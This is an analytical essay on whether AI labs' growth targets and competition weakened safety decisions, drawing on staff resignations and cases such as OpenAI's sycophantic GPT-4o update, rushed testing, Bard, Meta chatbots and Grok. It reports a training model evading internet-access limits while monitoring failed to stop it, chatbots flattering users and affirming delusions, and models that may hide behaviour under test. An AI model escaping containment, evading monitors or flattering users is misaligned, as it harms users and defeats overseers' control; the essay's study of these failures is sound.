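Hitzig was well placed to judge these incentives, but she was making a prediction, because the tests had only just begun and she could not have seen advertising change how the model behaved. She also rejected the idea that OpenAI had to choose between advertisements and a product only for the rich. She suggested that businesses could subsidize free users, or that an independent body could control how the company used people's conversations.

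### Warnings and the freedom to publish

Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had developed a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, described a milder version of the same problem when he left in October 2024. He accepted that a company could reasonably limit what its staff published, but he found OpenAI's limits too tight and wanted more independence. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He still recommended the company as a place to work, and it offered to support his next project.

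Brundage's account is valuable because he had no obvious quarrel with OpenAI. French-Owen, who liked the company even more, wrote that most of its safety work went unpublished and that it should release more. Three people with very different opinions of OpenAI therefore agree that it held back safety research, which makes this one of the best-supported claims in the testimony. However, a lab can restrict publication and still listen to internal warnings. Restricting publication affects safety decisions indirectly, because outside researchers can't check unpublished findings.

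Accounts of pressure on staff at Anthropic are less detailed. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team there researching safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was "in peril" from AI and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, himself included, to let their values govern their actions, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma didn't say where the pressure came from or give an example of a decision it had changed, so his letter is compatible with many explanations, including ordinary overwork.

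### The argument over trial and error

Besides the pace of work, Robinson's essay discussed the culture inside AI companies. He agreed with others who had quit that the companies were not careful enough, but he thought the debate had to move past specific rules and laws to that culture. He began with OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, writing that the company had "thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). But a company that learns this way depends on failures, so the method guarantees that they will keep happening.

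He argued that each failure can do more damage as models become more capable. His main example was that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI then tightened its security, but the controls failed again. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

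Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress in AI posed a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson argued, a lab may get no chance to correct its worst mistake and must get things nearly right the first time.

He therefore wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping airplanes or reactors safe. He also wanted a better science of alignment before anyone built a much stronger model.

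The part of the argument about growing damage can be challenged with evidence. Suppose each new model fails half as often as the last, but each failure does three times as much harm. Expected harm then rises by half with every model. If each failure did only 1.5 times as much harm, expected harm would fall by a quarter, and trial and error would be working. Robinson believes that harm is growing faster than safeguards are improving. The repeated failure after the Hugging Face breach supports his view, but two incidents are not enough to measure a trend.

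The point about irreversible failures does not depend on a trend. Suppose each launch carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson oversaw, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11%. Lessons from earlier launches could lower the risk of later ones, but nobody could use the lessons of the disaster itself.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. Bot Mutiny also quotes him on planned improvements, including more work with outside evaluators and monitoring that catches worrying behavior earlier in training. Constantin notes that, that same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of an Astra model that failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that launch dates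 do not always take priority over safety. Robinson, though, was concerned about failures that a company discovers only after they happen.

In March 2025, OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in a document called "How We Think About Safety and Alignment". The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, which would justify extreme caution with much weaker systems. It now expected a series of smaller steps, and concluded that the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It added that holding models back could make the eventual jump larger and give the public less time to adapt. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, judged the document strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them.

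Brundage, who had worked on OpenAI's cautious, staged release of the GPT-2 model in 2019, also objected when the company presented that release as a product of the old thinking. He said it was already an example of iterative deployment. He worried that the new document put the burden of proof on people who wanted caution and would let the company keep shipping until those people had overwhelming evidence of danger.

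Robinson's best example does not fully support either side of this dispute. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a slower launch schedule alone would not have prevented the breach. But OpenAI also cannot argue that it needed millions of users to discover the problem, because the failure happened in its own testing. Extra layers of protection there would have helped without keeping a useful product from anyone.

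The comparison with aviation is also less one-sided than Robinson's argument suggests. Aviation became safe partly through trial and error, as investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules afterward. But a manufacturer must also satisfy a regulator before its airplane carries passengers, and engineers know a good deal about how wings and engines fail, while AI developers lack comparable knowledge about their models. 爱范儿 reports Robinson's own observation that the field has no complete definition of alignment, and that models may recognize a test and hide how they would otherwise behave. A defender of iterative deployment could reply that careful planning is of limited use against failures nobody can describe. That reply is persuasive for dangers that first appear in a small and harmless form, but not for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious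 damage.

### When safety becomes a reason to race

Several former employees have emphasized competition between companies more than any one lab's culture. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the global race toward AGI a "very risky gamble". According to Bot Mutiny, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives".

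In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) explained how a lab could join that race out of concern for safety. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left in about August 2026. He believes that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted people who understood AGI's dangers to control it. But if staff think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they also have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Any precaution that risks falling behind then appears to reduce safety as well as revenue. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

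As evidence, Zarkesh described how Anthropic's strategy had changed. The company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. He also cited two safety policies that he believes gave way to competition. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It also decided to end its agreements not to keep certain business customers' data, then reversed that decision.

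Anthropic justifies developing more capable AI partly by its distrust of other AI companies. In his letter, Zarkesh argues that this gives staff a reason to keep distrusting those companies, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend. He argues that people who have built their identity around doing good have a similar motive, because they would otherwise have to admit that their work may have caused harm. He wrote that he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

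In the race model, such a belief could lower safety. The leader's safety level is at most its lead divided by its enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25 allow a maximum safety level of 0.8. If the leader comes to think worse of the rival and its enmity rises to 0.5, the maximum falls to 0.4. A leader with excellent motives may still take the larger risk because it considers a rival's victory so bad.

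Anthropic may still be right about its rivals. If another lab would be more reckless, staying ahead could be the safer choice, even if the people who believe this also find it comfortable to believe. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) opposes the strategy but lists points in its favor, including the political influence that commercial success brings and Anthropic's probable effect on its competitors' safety practices. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will gain a lead long enough to use for safety research, and expects it to be less than a month.

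By Zarkesh's own account, Anthropic has recently delayed its next large training run, moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work and let outside evaluators work inside the company. He gives it a great deal of credit for this. Anthropic may set a high bar for sacrifices that could reduce its lead, but these steps show that it does not always put its lead first.

Zarkesh was writing about competition and did not blame a revenue target, but his reasoning suggests how such a target could become hard to question. If a lab must lead for the sake of safety, it must also grow to pay for staying ahead. An employee who thinks the growth target is dangerous then has to argue against what colleagues regard as the safety plan.

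### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

People who have resigned are a small and unusual group, so evidence from those who stayed is valuable. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

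The signers are hard to dismiss as disgruntled, because they still had jobs to lose and many AI company employees own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable. Their number also suggests that labs haven't silenced all dissent. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than telling one's own manager that next week's launch should wait. The signers also chose to take part, and they were a minority of a workforce that includes more than 3,000 people at OpenAI alone, so we can't infer from the letter what the typical employee thinks.

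These employees asked for government support and an international effort, which makes more sense if they thought no lab could safely slow down alone. If they had thought their own company's targets were the main problem, they could have petitioned its board to loosen them. Constantin reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves supporting a slowdown by that autumn. The letter is therefore better evidence of concern about a race than about growth targets.

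### How reliable the accounts are

Leike, Kokotajlo, Hitzig and Robinson are four people from a company that employed more than 3,000 by mid-2025, and any company that large will have a few disillusioned employees, however it treats safety. Four is a more significant number compared with the few people who have held senior safety posts there. Leike and Robinson each led safety work, and a company loses more when people in such roles decide they can't do their jobs properly than when two random employees do. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, so there are fewer critics to hear from. The low turnover could mean that its staff are happier with its decisions, or that they share the reasoning he describes.

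Before May 2024, former employees' silence was especially weak evidence that they were satisfied. That month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting at risk shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal strongly suggests that he believed his complaint, though he could still have been mistaken about what the company would do. Staff may still be wary of speaking out for other reasons, such as OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

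Money can also affect people who do speak. After Robinson's essay, some readers said that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they have kept or sold, according to 爱范儿. Others replied that people without savings can't afford to speak and that being rich doesn't make a statement false. The second group has the better argument about truth. Wealth helps explain when people quit, but a critic who still holds shares has a financial reason to keep quiet. Disclosure would still help readers, because someone who has sold everything or joined a competitor has different incentives.

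Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his resignation statement, so his new employer stood to gain if people thought OpenAI was careless. He may equally have chosen Anthropic because he believed what he had written. Coxon criticized both of his former employers, which loyalty to a rival can't easily explain. Zarkesh criticized Anthropic and praised OpenAI for publishing closely guarded figures about its models, but noted that OpenAI might expect to benefit from rules based on those figures.

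Robinson has acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall found him a useful witness partly because he had come from outside Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI in 2023 as a skeptic about catastrophic risk. Robinson is not a programmer, but his team explained models and their risks to the public, which required him to understand the work of many technical teams. Marshall also suspected that after three years at OpenAI, Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions. That possibility matters more when weighing his views on superintelligence than when weighing his description of his own working days.

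The accounts are weakest on growth targets themselves. The table lists what each person could observe and what in their public criticism or praise comes closest to a growth target.

| Person | Could observe directly | Nearest thing to a growth target |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Computing power for his own team | "Shiny products" |
| Kokotajlo | Governance work and limits on publishing | The race to AGI |
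| Brundage | Advice to leaders and limits on publishing | None |
| French-Owen | A seven-week product launch | Subscriptions to ChatGPT Pro |
| Hitzig | Pricing and early safety policies | Advertising revenue and daily users |
| Sharma | Research on safeguards | None |
| Robinson | Safety reports for 12 launches | The pace of launches |
| Zarkesh | Research tools and Anthropic's internal debates | Staying at the frontier |

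No current or former employee is known to have tied a particular safety decision to a stated growth figure, such as the billion weekly users OpenAI wanted by the end of 2025. One reason may be confidentiality, since former employees can't reveal internal targets and test schedules. Safety researchers may also receive a launch date without hearing which forecast it has to satisfy. Or rivals' launches and a general preference for speed may matter more than any number. French-Owen wrote that colleagues measured everything in "pro subs", or subscriptions to ChatGPT's most expensive plan, but he didn't connect this with weaker safeguards. Hitzig did suggest a connection between OpenAI's pursuit of daily users and a more flattering chatbot, but she relied on press reports for it.

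## Release decisions reconstructed from inside accounts

The most detailed press account of the connection Hitzig suggested is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times in November 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI has also published its own account of the release at the center of the story, so we can compare the two.

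### Counting return visits

OpenAI began as a research laboratory, and its staff used to judge products mostly by how impressive the technology was. In early 2023, the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the move was controversial and that some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for his team.

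OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People stop using a tool that gives them bad answers, but they can also return to one because it flatters them or because they depend on it.

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. The company's leaders therefore had some warning a month before the April release, though the emails were about versions already in use.

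### The version called HH

The April release was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. To make such an update, engineers have the model write many responses, score them with several reward signals, and train it to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare.

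OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for longer than that. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's collection of excerpts from a Wall Street Journal story, describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

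For the April update, engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that the winner was a version called HH internally, which users preferred and were more likely to come back to the next day. So users' approval influenced both the training of the update and the choice among candidates.

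HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off. It did too much to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account describes a vaguer warning. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, although some said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal test reports. But if the Times' sources are right, the people who approved the launch could have learned what was wrong by asking the team.

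OpenAI said it had to choose between good test results and expert testers' subjective impressions, and that it launched because users had responded well. It later described the launch decision as "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who decided.

Model Behavior's objection also had little formal weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI tested for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for models discouraged the behavior and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

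OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when another user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

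### Back to a version that also flattered

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. The company described GG's responses as "more balanced", but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding.

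The choice of GG is in some ways more revealing than the release of HH, because by then everyone knew about the problem. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute it to the model's abilities, not its popularity, so a company with no growth target could have made the same choice.

GG also matters more than HH in assessing harm, because HH was public for only a few days. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide and died on April 11, two weeks before HH came out.

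These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely people may have used it more.

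### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI improved GPT-5 again in October. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians disagreed up to 29% of the time about what counted as a good response. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its users, about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal intent in a given week, and that the same share showed signs of a strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

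Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. He said users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, and adults could soon have erotic conversations.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

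A 5% increase in about ten weeks was a modest goal, and a company can gain that much in harmless ways, such as by making its product faster. OpenAI also wanted a billion weekly users by the same deadline, 25% more than the 800 million it had. No employee has said that OpenAI removed a particular safeguard to reach the 5% goal, and it isn't clear whether Turley's message came before or after Altman's announcement.

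In his December "code red" memo, Altman also mentioned user signals like those OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o, according to the Journal excerpts. By then the company had promised to test new models for sycophancy, so such signals may have been less dangerous than in April.

### What the measures missed

OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. Worse, harm to users can increase return visits, which are then counted as success. Suppose a company tests a new version on 100,000 people, and 150 of them become so attached to it that they use it every day instead of every other day. The average daily return rate then rises by 0.075 percentage points. That increase is too small to decide most tests, but it favors the version that harmed those 150 people.

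An A/B test also ends long before some kinds of harm appear. A person can enjoy a week of praise and, six months later, regret a decision it encouraged. OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people neglect what nobody measures, except that Model Behavior looked for the problem and found it. The company had the right information but gave more weight to the quantitative evidence.

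The reason the metrics outweighed the testers' impressions is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that management approved HH to prioritize engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries support the weaker claim that performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions. A manager who wanted more daily users would have launched HH, but so would one who believed that people know which chatbot serves them best.

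OpenAI's later conduct doesn't settle the question either. It withdrew HH within days and then released a safer model that some users disliked, which a company interested only in growth would have been less likely to do. But it withdrew HH amid public ridicule, and it moved back toward a friendlier chatbot when GPT-5 failed to appeal to users. Better evidence would be a message in which whoever approved HH gave a usage target as the reason.

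Georgetown's brief also lists earlier departures of OpenAI safety staff as background to the update. These departures are weak evidence about HH, because many of those researchers studied how to control much more capable future systems. The team responsible for judging ChatGPT's tone still existed, and it objected.

### The May 2024 launch of GPT-4o

HH's testers don't seem to have run out of time, but time was the main complaint when OpenAI first launched GPT-4o a year earlier. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and some safety staff felt pressure to rush through the tests required by the new Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and one person said, "We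 basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously but in the company's defense, said he had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback plan with leaders including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said the week was long enough to complete the tests but the schedule was "squeezed", and that afterward the team had said, "Let's not do it again."

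OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and would allow more time in the future.

The fallback plan was a good precaution. In aspiration-level theory, a deadline is dangerous when the safe choice means missing it, and the plan let OpenAI launch on time with either version. But it depended on the tests finding any serious problem within a week and on someone having time to understand the results. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time for its analysis.

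The week covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers tried to make versions of the model misbehave between early March, two months before the launch, and late June, more than a month after it. Some of the later testing may have concerned the features OpenAI had held back.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the final tests of GPT-4o, so his account suggests that the problem was not limited to one launch. The cause of the rush is less clear, but OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so its leaders may have chosen the date with Google in mind. Employees expected the model to pass the tests, and it did, but they complained about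 how the company had treated its new safety rules.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, two weeks before the release of HH, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that short test periods had become normal at OpenAI. Her article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), relied on eight people familiar with the company's testing, who blamed competition for the short periods. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, before its planned release. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months in.

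OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and care.

Automated testing works well for some dangers. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. A person who holds 200 conversations a day for 20 working days has about a 33% chance of seeing it. A program that runs 30,000 conversations overnight has a 95% chance. But automated tests find only the problems someone has thought to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so running its existing tests more often would not have caught the problem with HH. Skilled testers also need time to work out how to get the most from an unfamiliar model.

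METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, confirmed on the record that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more effort might have produced higher scores. Short tests can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when a lab's safeguards depend on the score.

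Criddle also reported two complaints that had less to do with time. OpenAI had promised to test customized versions of its models, for instance by training them further on virology to see how much they could help someone make a virus more transmissible. It had done this only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. Such tests require outside experts, special data and computing power, so they compete with product work for resources. OpenAI said there was no agreed method for these tests and that it was confident in its own method.

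The other complaint was that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of a model that engineers then keep improving. A former employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models. They may have been, but the HH episode soon showed that changes that look harmless individually can noticeably alter a model's behavior when combined, and OpenAI concluded in its account of the episode that no launch is small.

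Comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI had previewed o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, so the final week was not the only chance to study it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the contrast without this qualification. GPT-4 was also a much less familiar kind of system when its testers began. Even so, OpenAI denied only that test periods had become worse, not that they had become shorter.

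### Google's Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and pushed to add similar AI to the company's main products within months. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal, describes employees' warnings about Bard, Google's first public chatbot. It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote in February 2023, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message that nearly 7,000 people saw.

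Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, told the team in December that the company might have to compromise to release products faster. She said child safety would still require a perfect score, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. In March, members of her team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready, and people familiar with the matter said she overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterward and called it an experiment.

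Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The Bloomberg report doesn't connect any injury to Bard's advice.

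No user or revenue target appears in this account, and the pressure clearly came from a rival. If Gennai is right, the decision-makers also received the warning and judged the risks acceptable. Any failure here would then differ from one in which a warning never reaches the decision-makers.

### Meta's chatbot companions

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children and, in January 2026, made public court documents with internal messages in which employees warned about the company's chatbots. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them.

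Mark Zuckerberg accepted part of this advice. Messages from February 2024 indicate that he wanted to block such characters and to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers. According to a meeting summary, he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a message based on choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

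That phrase is secondhand, and the filing cites no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents and pointed out that they show him ordering some protections.

Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in August 2025 that Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. After Reuters asked about the passages, Meta said they were mistaken and removed them. It withdrew its companion chatbots from teenagers in January 2026 while it built a new version.

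Some evidence suggests that popularity mattered. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, Horwitz reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Fortune (2025) relayed a similar report that he had pushed to loosen the restrictions. Meta called the tests in that report "manufactured". But Zuckerberg announced his goal of a billion people using Meta's assistant in January 2025, nearly a year after the decisions described in the court filing. Any pressure for popularity behind those decisions would have to have come from an earlier, unpublished target or a general wish for more engaging products.

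### Grok's image editing

xAI had an explicit measure of use. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post that Elon Musk promoted "user active seconds" at meeting after meeting in 2025. This counts how long people spend talking to xAI's chatbot, Grok, so a chatbot that takes twice as long to solve a problem can score twice as high. The instructions for one of Grok's companion characters told it to be extremely jealous and to expect users' undivided adoration.

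Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. Later that month, xAI added Grok's image editing to X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person.

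*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, by Gold for CNN, cites one anonymous source who said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal. Another source said staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content. Neither said who approved the December release.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). X later blocked revealing images of real people in places where they were illegal. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refused illegal requests,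 apart from occasional bugs that the company fixed immediately. xAI began hiring more safety staff.

Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. Publicity may explain much of the rise, but a company that judges itself by usage would have counted that month as a success. Judging success by usage doesn't fully explain the release, though, because Musk had long opposed what he considered censorship of AI and might have loosened the restrictions without any growth goal.

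### Anonymous sources and notorious cases

Most of these accounts rely partly on anonymous sources, several of whom feared for their jobs. Some may be repeating what a colleague told them, so eight anonymous sources may provide fewer than eight independent observations. Reporters are also more likely to hear from unhappy employees, while staff who speak with the company's permission have an incentive to defend it. The accounts are strongest where a company, a named person or a document confirms them.

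| Case | Known target or deadline | Confirmed on the record or in documents | Known only from anonymous accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Launch date in May | The launch was stressful, and OpenAI promised more time in the future | Staff complained, and testers had one week |
| o3, 2025 | Planned release date in April | Test periods became shorter, and METR had little time | Some testers had less than a week |
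| HH, 2025 | None for this release | Testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched anyway | Model Behavior discussed sycophancy on Slack |
| Code Orange, 2025 | 5% more daily users by year's end | A later code red gave priority to ChatGPT | The message and its goal |
| Bard, 2023 | None | Gennai passed on the risks, and senior leaders approved | Gennai overruled her team |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | None | Safety staff objected in writing | Zuckerberg complained that the chatbots were boring |
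| Grok, 2025 | "User active seconds", with no known figure | xAI restricted image generation afterward | Staff warned managers, and Musk opposed restrictions |

The strongest evidence that a lab launched despite a warning comes from HH and Bard, but neither launch is known to have been tied to a growth figure. The clearest growth figure is the Code Orange goal, but nobody has reported that OpenAI overruled a warning to reach it. The 2024 launch of GPT-4o comes closest to combining a growth target with a launch despite a warning. It had a fixed date, staff complained, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. However, there was also a fallback plan, and the model passed its tests.

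These cases became known because something went wrong or somebody was angry. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, and it publicly explained how it had approved only one of them. If testers objected to other updates that then caused no trouble, few outsiders would hear of it.

Suppose a lab releases 100 updates, 20 of them over testers' objections. Two of those 20 go badly, and so do two of the other 80. A reporter who investigates the four failures will find that testers' warnings were ignored in half of them, even though 18 of the 20 warnings were false alarms. An executive who has seen many false alarms may sincerely expect the next warning to be false too.

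Ignoring these objections can still be a mistake. In this example, an objection raises the chance of a bad launch from 2.5% to 10%. If a delay would fix the problem, the company should delay after every objection whenever a bad launch does more than ten times as much harm as waiting. After HH, OpenAI made a similar promise, that it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

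## Safety promises compared with what labs delivered

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised that testers' concerns could block a launch. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept this promise, because the company rarely publishes what its testers say. A promise of computing power for safety research should be easier to check, especially if it includes a figure and a deadline.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

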